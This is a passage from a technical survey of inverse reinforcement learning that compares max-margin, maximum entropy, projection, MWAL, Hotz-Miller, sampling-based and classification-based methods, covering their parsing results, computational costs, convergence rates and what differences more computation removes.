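The low scores from training on one section are probably due to missing grammar rules rather than bad weights. The baseline's precision on new sentences was 86.70% but its recall was only 57.61%, whereas both were above 91% on the training sentences. A grammar taken from one section will lack rules that many new sentences need, and no loss function can make up for that. The perceptron and MWAL fitted the training sentences best, but their advantage did not carry over to new ones.

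### Why projection failed

Projection did worse than the baseline at every training set size. Even on its training sentences, it parsed only 39% perfectly when trained on all 20 sections, compared with 57% for the baseline.

The update itself suggests a reason. It can be written as

θ_new = (1 − β)θ + β(Φ_E − Φ_θ),

so the old scores fade and averages of the errors in rule counts replace them. A rule that the parser uses about as often as the treebank does ends up with a weight near zero, whether the rule is common or extremely rare. The baseline's scores, which make rare rules expensive, are lost.

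Neu and Szepesvári ran projection without its mixture of policies, so the result is weak evidence about Abbeel and Ng's complete algorithm. The mixture might not have helped much, though, because it only guarantees that rule counts match on average, and a parser can match them on average while making opposite mistakes in different sentences.

### What the comparison left out

The maximum entropy result is not a clean test of that loss either, because the experiment used a list of 50 trees for each sentence instead of summing over all of them. With a list of one tree, the update would be the perceptron's, so the experiment tested a method between the perceptron and maximum entropy. Neu and Szepesvári considered the full sum intractable because the MDP for the whole grammar has infinitely many trajectories. But each sentence has a finite number of trees under their grammar, and a parser can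 sum over them by replacing the maximum in its usual algorithm with a sum.

Finkel, Kleeman and Manning (2008), in *Efficient, Feature-based, Conditional Random Field Parsing*, had already done this on sentences of the same length. Training their model with only rules as grammar features took 12 minutes per pass for 20 passes, or about four hours. They updated the weights after every 15 sentences instead of once per pass, which helps explain why they needed so few passes. An exact maximum entropy comparison would therefore have been feasible in 2009.

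Neu and Szepesvári cite their large error reductions as evidence that the training method matters. Taskar and colleagues, using nearly the same max-margin objective, had improved F1 only from 87.99 to 88.20. Neu and Szepesvári's max-margin parser started from a much weaker baseline and reached a similar score, 88.11. Finkel and colleagues improved their parser from 86.7 to 88.5 by switching to discriminative training, partly with the help of extra features for words. Richer grammar features then raised the score to 90.9, a larger gain than the switch had produced.

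Parsing also avoids some of the hardest problems in IRL. Every action has a deterministic outcome, so the experiment can't show how causal entropy differs from the 2008 trajectory model in random environments. The features are all rule counts on a common scale, so it also can't show the sensitivity to units that affects projection, MWAL and max-margin planning.

### Partial repeats

No later study appears to have repeated the whole comparison on parsing. Auli and Lopez tested softmax-margin on a different kind of parser, and two other studies each repeated part of the comparison.

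Bauer, Nakajima and colleagues (2017), in *Optimizing for Measure of Performance in Max-Margin Parsing*, varied only the margin loss. They used slack rescaling on sentences of up to 20 words, and made it workable by tracking the numbers of correct and incorrect phrases during the search. Treating all wrong trees as equally bad gave an F1 of 89.00. Counting incorrect phrases gave 90.32, and using F1 itself, measured on the trees before conversion to binary form, gave 90.82. The choice of ℓ made a difference of 1.8 points, several times the gaps among Neu and Szepesvári's best three methods in cross-validation. A max-margin parser with a better ℓ than rule counts might also have done better in their 2009 comparison.

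Ratia and colleagues also tested MWAL outside parsing, on the sailing problem, where the expert's return was −11.76. MWAL's return averaged −15,440 when the program found feature expectations by repeated updates and −395 when it used matrix inversion. Both methods solve the same equation, so a gap that large may reflect numerical details more than the loss. *Probabilistic inverse reinforcement learning in unknown environments* (2013) included max-margin planning, MWAL, projection and maximum entropy in its comparisons. In blackjack, max-margin planning and MWAL failed to reproduce the expert's policy even with 10,000 demonstrations. Maximum entropy did better but didn't improve with more data.

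*Fast and Accurate Neural CRF Constituency Parsing* (Zhang, Zhou and Li, 2020) is the closest repeat of the comparison on parsing, using a neural network, sentences of all lengths and an exact sum over trees. Zhang, Zhou and Li trained the same network with the max-margin loss and with the log loss that maximum entropy uses. On English development data, max-margin scored 93.72 and log loss 93.60. On two Chinese collections, log loss was ahead by about half a point, but Zhang, Zhou and Li had chosen the margin size on English and did not tune it for Chinese. The loss mattered less than the settings for dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Returning to an earlier parser's dropout settings lowered their final parser's score by about 1 point in English and up to 1.6 in Chinese.

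## The algorithmic differences that remain

Two programs can minimise the same loss on the same demonstrations and still differ in speed, the weights they stop at and the policy they return. Some of these differences disappear if the programs run for longer, but others remain because the programs are solving slightly different problems.

### One best plan or a sum over plans

Computing the model's features is usually the slowest part of each update. At zero temperature the features come from one best plan, while at a positive temperature they are averaged over all plans.

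For plans with a fixed number of steps, max-margin planning and maximum entropy methods need similar amounts of computation. With T steps, S states and A actions per state in a deterministic environment, the Viterbi algorithm finds the best plan with about T × S × A additions and comparisons. The forward-backward algorithm makes two passes of that size and replaces each comparison with a sum of exponentials. When actions have random outcomes, value iteration and soft value iteration both need up to S² × A multiplications per sweep through the states. If the problem discounts later rewards by a factor of γ per step, each sweep of either method multiplies the error by at most γ. At γ = 0.99, reducing the error a thousandfold takes up to 688 sweeps.

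On a road map, finding one best route has a bigger advantage over summing over all routes. A* searches outwards from the start, guided by an estimate of the remaining distance, and often finds the best route after looking at a small part of the map. The sum has to include routes through roads on the far side of town, even if they hardly affect the total.

The gap is much wider if routes may not visit any junction twice. When every road has a positive cost, this rule doesn't affect a planner, because the best route never loops. But the usual backward pass for the sum includes routes with loops, and it can't exclude them without tracking every junction visited so far. An 11-by-11 grid of junctions has about 1.6 × 10²⁴ loop-free routes between opposite corners, and a planner finds the best one almost instantly. For general maps, nobody knows an efficient way to compute the exact sum, and finding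 one would also solve a large class of counting problems that most computer scientists believe are intractable.

Matching 50 taxis to 50 passengers is similar. A standard algorithm finds the best assignment in roughly 50³ = 125,000 steps, but a standard exact formula for the sum over all assignments needs more than 10¹⁶ steps. Randomised algorithms can approximate that sum efficiently, so an approximate version of maximum entropy may still be possible.

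### Gradients and subgradients

The hard maximum often takes less computation, but the resulting loss is harder to minimise. Suppose the demonstrated route beats its only competitor by a margin g, and the loss is max(0, 1 − g) + 0.05g². The minimum is at g = 1, where the slope jumps from −0.9 to 0.1. At g = 0.99 the slope is still about −0.9, so an update with step size 0.5 overshoots to 1.44. The step size must therefore shrink for the updates to converge.

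With a log-sum-exp, the gradient shrinks smoothly to zero at the minimum, so a constant step size works. If every plan's feature vector has length at most G, the curvature of the softmax-margin loss is at most λ + G²/η. Gradient descent with step size 1/(λ + G²/η) then converges, and each update removes at least a fraction λ/(λ + G²/η) of the remaining error. Lowering the temperature η tenfold can therefore require about ten times as many updates.

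Zhang, Saha and Vishwanathan (2013), in *Accelerated Training of Max-Margin Markov Networks with Kernels*, compare how many updates different methods need to come within ε of the minimum. In the table, N is the number of possible plans. The bundle method approximates the loss from all the slopes it has computed so far.

| Loss | Method | Inner problem | Updates, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|---|
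| Softmax-margin | Bundle method | Sum over plans | (1/λ) log(1/ε) |
| Max-margin | Bundle method | One best plan | G²/(λε) |
| Max-margin | Exponentiated gradient | Sum over plans | G² log N/(λε) |
| Max-margin | Zhang, Saha and Vishwanathan | Sum over plans | G√(log N/(λε)) |

Ignoring the other factors, reaching an error of one in a million takes about 14 updates at the first rate, a million at the second and a thousand at the last. The paper calls the first loss a conditional random field loss, but the formula it gives has the task loss inside the exponential, so the loss is softmax-margin.

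In general, no method that treats a non-smooth loss as a black box can beat a rate of 1/ε. The algorithm in the last row beats it by smoothing the maximum with an entropy term. The term's weight acts as a temperature, which the algorithm lowers during training to about 4% of its starting value after 10 updates and 0.06% after 100. However, every update requires a sum over plans, so the method loses the main computational advantage of max-margin planning, and only the slower methods remain for loop-free routes.

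These rates probably matter less in IRL than they appear to in the table. With a few hundred demonstrations, sampling error is usually far larger than one in a million, so there is little point in minimising the loss that accurately.

The choice between additive and multiplicative updates also affects speed, and it can change the learned weights if the loss has more than one minimum. Suppose the commuter always takes the park road and a perceptron starts from weights of (−1, −0.1) on kilometres and lights, with step size 0.3. The additive update stops at (−0.7, −0.7), which makes a light as bad as one kilometre. The multiplicative update stops at about (−0.55, −0.33), which makes a light as bad as 0.6 kilometres. Both sets of weights have zero loss, so more training would not change them.

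### One plan, a stochastic policy or a mixture

Max-margin planning returns a single best plan or a deterministic policy, while maximum causal entropy returns a stochastic policy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that the soft-optimal policy is unique at any positive temperature. At zero temperature, several policies can be tied for optimal, and the planner's tie-breaking rule then determines which one it returns.

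Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm and MWAL return a mixture of earlier policies. A single stochastic policy can reproduce its visitation counts:

π(a|s) = μ(s,a) / Σ_b μ(s,b).

Because the counts are the same, the expected return is the same under every reward, but the individual trips can still differ. Suppose the commuter passes two forks, and both branches of the first lead to the second. One policy turns left twice, the other turns right twice, and the mixture uses each on half the days. The converted policy chooses left or right with equal probability at each fork, so on half the days it turns once in each direction, which the mixture never does. This difference would matter to a traffic forecaster but not to someone interested only in average return.

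A learner can also train with a soft loss and then plan with a hard maximum. For the commuter who takes the park road on half of all days and each of the other two routes on a quarter, the fitted weights are (−0.69, −0.69). Under those weights, the stochastic policy's average return is −3.81, the same as the commuter's. The hard maximum always selects the park road, which returns −3.47. The higher return is a real improvement if the commuter takes the other routes by mistake, but it may not be if the commuter takes them for a reason the features leave out, such as shopping on the way.

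### Four methods that differ in one policy

Maximum causal entropy IRL and three methods from economics differ in only one ingredient. Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates*, show that all four maximise the likelihood of the demonstrated actions under a policy of the form

π_θ(a|s) ∝ exp(Q_π̃(s,a)/η), where
Q_π̃(s,a) = θ·φ(s,a) + Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a) Σ_b π̃(b|s′)[Q_π̃(s′,b) − η log π̃(b|s′)].

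Q_π̃(s,a) is the value of taking action a now and following some policy π̃ afterwards, with the usual entropy bonus. The uphill direction is

(1/η) Σ_s μ_E(s) Σ_a [π_E(a|s) − π_θ(a|s)] Φ_π̃(s,a),

where Φ_π̃(s,a) is the expected feature total from taking a in s and then following π̃. The methods differ in the choice of π̃, which determines how they estimate the soft value of the future.

| Method | The policy π̃ | Work for each reward update |
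|---|---|---|
| Maximum causal entropy | Soft-optimal policy for the current weights | Solve the soft Bellman recursion |
| Nested fixed point (Rust) | The same | The same |
| Conditional choice probabilities (Hotz and Miller) | Estimate of the demonstrator's policy | Multiply matrices |
| Nested pseudo-likelihood (Aguirregabiria and Mira) | The same estimate, then the policy fitted in the previous round | Multiply matrices |

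Suppose the learner knows exactly how often the commuter takes each route (½ for the park road, ¼ for each of the others) but uses distance as its only feature. No weight on distance can reproduce these choices, because the bridge route is shorter than the park route and the commuter uses it less. At η = 1, maximum causal entropy gives a weight of −0.0543 per kilometre. Hotz and Miller's method gives −0.071, because it calculates the junction's value as if the commuter will keep choosing the park road two thirds of the time, but under the fitted policy the commuter chooses it slightly less than half the time. Nested pseudo-likelihood starts from −0.071, recalculates the junction's value with the fitted policy, and reaches −0.0545 in the second round.

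More data would not close the gap between −0.071 and −0.0543, since the learner already knows the true frequencies. With unlimited data, Hotz and Miller's method agrees with maximum causal entropy only if some reward in the model reproduces the demonstrator's policy. In this example, more rounds of nested pseudo-likelihood close the gap. If π̃ stops changing, it equals π_θ, and the gradient is then the maximum causal entropy gradient. The maximum causal entropy loss is convex for linear rewards, so the weights must also minimise it. But nested pseudo-likelihood is guaranteed to reach these weights only if the first policy estimate is close enough to the right one.

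The two kinds of algorithm look like this side by side.

| Stage | Maximum causal entropy, nested fixed point | Hotz and Miller, nested pseudo-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Estimate the demonstrator's policy and its state visits | Do the same, and set π̃ to the estimated policy |
| Start of each round | (There is only one round) | Compute the future visits from every state and action under π̃ |
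| Each reward update | Solve for the soft-optimal policy, compute its state visits, then take a gradient step | Multiply the stored visits by the rewards and features, then take a gradient step |
| When the weights settle | Stop | Set π̃ to the fitted policy and start another round, or stop after one round for Hotz and Miller |

The first stage also removes the effect of chance variation in the observed transitions, which makes maximum causal entropy differ from likelihood on finite samples from random environments. The learner estimates how the demonstrator chooses and then computes the expected visits from the known transition probabilities. For the commuter who used the second level crossing on six of ten trips, this gives an average saving of 0.6 minutes and a weight of 0.41 per minute, however often the barrier happened to be up. However, the learner needs a policy estimate for every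 state the demonstrator might reach, including states missing from the recordings.

In their appendix, Sanghvi and colleagues report computing times for a 10,000-state version of MountainCar, a standard test in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill. Maximum causal entropy took 114.86 seconds per reward update, including 105.75 seconds for the soft Bellman recursion. Nested pseudo-likelihood took 1.84 seconds per update, plus 24.39 seconds at the start of each round. The stored visits take a lot of memory, because 10,000 states require a table of 100 million numbers for each action.

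| Total training time in seconds | Maximum causal entropy | Nested pseudo-likelihood | Hotz and Miller |
|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar, 10,000 states | 4,196 | 589 | 194 |
| Objectworld, 16×16 grid | 32 | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| Objectworld, 64×64 grid | 10,699 | 341 | 104 |

Sanghvi and colleagues then compared accuracy in three environments. They measured the likelihood of the expert's path, the return of the learned stochastic policy, the return of the best policy under the learned reward, and EPIC, a distance between reward functions.

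In Obstacleworld, a deterministic grid, three features marked the path, the obstacles and the goal. A few trajectories are enough to estimate such broad features, and maximum causal entropy did well on every measure. The two approximate methods did poorly on likelihood, stochastic return and EPIC distance until they had more data. MountainCar had a separate feature for every state, so data about one state gave no information about the others. All the methods did badly in MountainCar until about 400 trajectories, and then did equally well. In Objectworld, where a small neural network represented the reward, the methods did not differ clearly at any amount of data. These results come from three random seeds in the first two environments and five in the third.

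Another Obstacleworld experiment removed the policy estimates from part of the grid. Nested pseudo-likelihood still recovered the reward when the estimates were missing along the central corridor, because those on either side led back towards the goal. It failed when the estimates were missing for all the states below the corridor, whereas maximum causal entropy recovered the reward in both cases.

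The failures with little data are puzzling. Sanghvi and colleagues ran ten rounds and saw no change in π̃ after the third. If both methods had used the same estimated visits, a policy that no longer changes should match the maximum causal entropy solution. Perhaps the policy had not quite settled, or perhaps maximum causal entropy took its feature averages directly from the trajectories. In the second case, the experiment compared two ways of using the data as well as two ways of estimating soft values. The speed advantage is clear either way, and the approximate methods seem the better choice when there are plenty of demonstrations.

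### Sampling the sum

In large or continuous problems, even one pass over all the states may be too expensive. The learner can instead draw M trajectories from a distribution q and estimate the sum at η = 1 as

Z(θ) ≈ (1/M) Σ_j exp(θ·Φ(ξ_j)) / q(ξ_j).

Dividing by q corrects for drawing some trajectories more often than others, so the estimate's average is exactly Z. But the loss uses log Z, and the logarithm of the estimate is too low on average. If the learner draws the commuter's three routes with equal probability and the weights are (−1, −1), the estimate of log Z is too low by an average of 0.12 with one sample, 0.07 with two and about 0.01 with ten.

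Sampling works much less well if q rarely produces good plans. Suppose a route has 30 two-way forks and each wrong turn lowers the reward by 5. The best route then supplies 82% of the sum Z, but if q chooses turns at random, each sample has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of being that route. The best of a thousand random routes will usually have six or seven wrong turns, which makes the estimate of log Z too low by 16 or more. Guided cost learning, a method from 2016, avoids this by drawing samples from a policy trained on the current reward, although training that policy is itself a planning problem.

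Relative entropy IRL, another sampling method, compares trajectories with those of a baseline policy. Snoswell and colleagues show that it is the 2008 maximum entropy model with a different reference distribution, so its sampling method also works for the 2008 model after a small change to the weights. Because the transition probabilities cancel, the learner doesn't need a model of the environment. However, more samples only bring its estimates closer to those of the 2008 model. At the first level crossing, it would still converge to the prediction that the barrier is up on 98% of trips through the crossing.

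### The Recursive Deep IRL bound

Ghanem, Howell and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out to update a reward after every observation, for example to work out what a hostile radar is trying to do while it tracks a target. The logarithm of a sum makes this difficult because it does not split into one term per observation. They replace it with the average reward of sampled trajectories, which gives the moment-matching loss

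E_q[θ·Φ(ξ)] − θ·Φ_E.

They describe this as an upper bound on the maximum entropy loss, but Jensen's inequality gives a bound in the other direction. The logarithm is concave, so the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms:

log Z(θ) = log E_q[exp(θ·Φ(ξ))/q(ξ)] ≥ E_q[θ·Φ(ξ)] + H(q).

Subtracting θ·Φ_E from both sides shows that the moment-matching loss plus the entropy of q is a *lower* bound on the maximum entropy loss. For the commuter who always takes the park road, with the three routes sampled equally, the two sides are as follows.

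| Weights | Maximum entropy loss | Moment-matching loss plus H(q) |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | 0.551 | 0.432 |
| (−10, −10) | 0.0001 | −5.57 |

As the weights grow, the maximum entropy loss approaches zero while the moment-matching loss falls without limit.

In their 2026 version, Ghanem and colleagues obtain an upper bound by assuming that the total cost and the sampling density stay within fixed limits. A reversed form of Jensen's inequality then applies, with an added constant that depends on those limits. The bound is valid but not very informative, because any bounded function becomes an upper bound on any other if we add a large enough constant. If total rewards can differ by 100 and q is uniform, the constant has to be about 94 to cover every case. Lowering such a loose bound by a few units need not lower the maximum entropy loss.

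A better justification for the method comes from the gap in Jensen's inequality, which is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of q from the maximum entropy distribution P_θ. The gap is zero when the sampling policy matches the current reward. The gradient of the moment-matching loss with q held fixed then equals the maximum entropy gradient, since both are the model's features minus the demonstrated ones. The updates are therefore sensible as long as q stays close to P_θ. Otherwise, they can move the weights in the wrong direction, and a better optimiser for the reward would not fix that.

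The algorithm also scales each update by a matrix built from second derivatives of the cost, as Newton's method does. For a linear reward, these derivatives are all zero, so the matrix contains no information about the curvature of the maximum entropy loss. For a neural network, the matrix depends on the demonstration's second derivatives minus the sample's, and the scaled update is not guaranteed to point in a direction that reduces the loss.

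On a scale where the expert's reward is 1, the recursive method averaged 0.68 on MountainCar, compared with 0.253 for the best alternative. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, it averaged 0.803, compared with 0.799 for the best alternative. These averages cover the whole of training, so they reflect how quickly a method learns as well as how good a reward it learns. In a draft of the paper, batch training with the moment-matching loss scored 1,846 on MountainCar, compared with 1,806 for guided cost learning and 4,862 for the recursive method. Replacing the maximum entropy loss made almost no difference, so the gain seems to come from updating more often and scaling the steps.

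### Learning a reward without repeated planning

Taking the planner out of the training loop also saves computation. Arora and Doshi describe SCIRL, which treats IRL as classification. It first estimates Φ_E(s,a), the features that follow action a in state s if the demonstrator then carries on as usual. It then trains a classifier that scores each action as θ·Φ_E(s,a), and the classifier's weights θ are the reward weights. Like Hotz and Miller's method, SCIRL fixes later behaviour at the demonstrator's policy, but it has no entropy term. An extension called CSI uses regression when the transition probabilities are unknown.

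*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) goes further by dropping the reward weights. Its method, GenPQR, starts from the reward log π_E(a|s), which reproduces the demonstrator's choices at η = 1, and converts it into an equivalent reward with a chosen average in each state:

Σ_a m(a|s) r(s,a) = g(s).

The user chooses the distribution m and the values g. For example, m can put all its weight on an action whose reward is known, such as doing nothing. The method then has three steps.

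1. Train a classifier to estimate log π_E(a|s).
2. Solve Q(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) − g(s) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a) Σ_b m(b|s′) Q(s′,b).
3. Set r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Σ_b m(b|s) Q(s,b) + g(s).

The equation in the second step contains no maximum or log-sum-exp over actions, so it is linear in Q. The learner solves it once with a short series of regressions on recorded transitions.

Suppose the user sets the rewards of the motorway and the bridge to zero for the commuter who takes the park road on half of all days. With γ = 1, Q is log ⅓ for the bridge and log ⅔ for the park road, so the park road's reward is log 2 ≈ 0.69. At home, the side street's Q is log ¾ + log ⅓ = log ¼, the same as the motorway's, so its reward is zero. The learned reward is 0.69 for the park road and zero for every other action, which reproduces the 50/25/25 split exactly.

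That reward contains no information about kilometres or traffic lights, so it gives no value for a new road. The paper proves that the normalisation does not affect comparisons between policies in the original environment, but it can matter when the transitions or the discount factor change. A wrong value for g would then give wrong predictions that more computation would not correct.

GenPQR also depends on seeing every action often enough. One term in its error bound grows with one over the square root of the smallest action probability, so a minimum of 1% multiplies that term by ten. If the commuter always takes the park road, the estimated probability of taking the bridge is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity, so the learner has to replace the zero with some small probability. Max-margin planning does not have this problem when the demonstrator always makes the same choice.

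The experiments compare GenPQR with DeepPQR, an earlier method that learns only from transitions in which the demonstrator took one fixed reference action. With 200 trajectories and a rare reference action, the mean squared reward error was 0.91 for GenPQR and 2.60 for DeepPQR. With 2,500 trajectories and a common reference action, it was 0.60 for GenPQR and 0.70 for DeepPQR. When the number of actions rose to 40, DeepPQR's error exceeded 4 while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5. These results are good evidence for learning from all the actions, but they don't show how much accuracy, if any, GenPQR loses by avoiding repeated planning.

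Classical maximum entropy training guarantees steady improvement by solving a whole reinforcement learning problem before each reward update. Adversarial methods avoid that computation by training the policy against a classifier meant to distinguish it from the expert, but they lose the guarantee. *Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Diwan, Tateo and colleagues (2026), aims to keep the guarantee while using a planner to make only small, local changes to the policy between reward updates.

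### What more computation can remove

The table assumes that the demonstrations, features and loss stay the same.

| Difference | Does more computation remove it? |
|---|---|
| Gradient or subgradient steps | Yes, with suitable step sizes, if the loss has one minimum |
| Additive or multiplicative updates | Yes, if the loss has one minimum and the user knows the signs of the weights |
| Nested pseudo-likelihood or maximum causal entropy | Yes, if the rounds converge |
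| Sampled or exact sum over plans | Yes, if the samples can reach every plan |
| Moment matching or maximum entropy | Only if the sampling policy keeps up with the reward |
| Hotz and Miller or maximum causal entropy | No, it takes more data and a reward model that fits the demonstrator |
| One best plan or a sum over plans | No, because this changes the temperature |
| One plan, a stochastic policy or a mixture | No, although a stochastic policy can match a mixture's average return |
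| GenPQR's choice of m and g | No |

In practice, differences from the top of the table can still change which method comes first, as step sizes did in the parser comparison.
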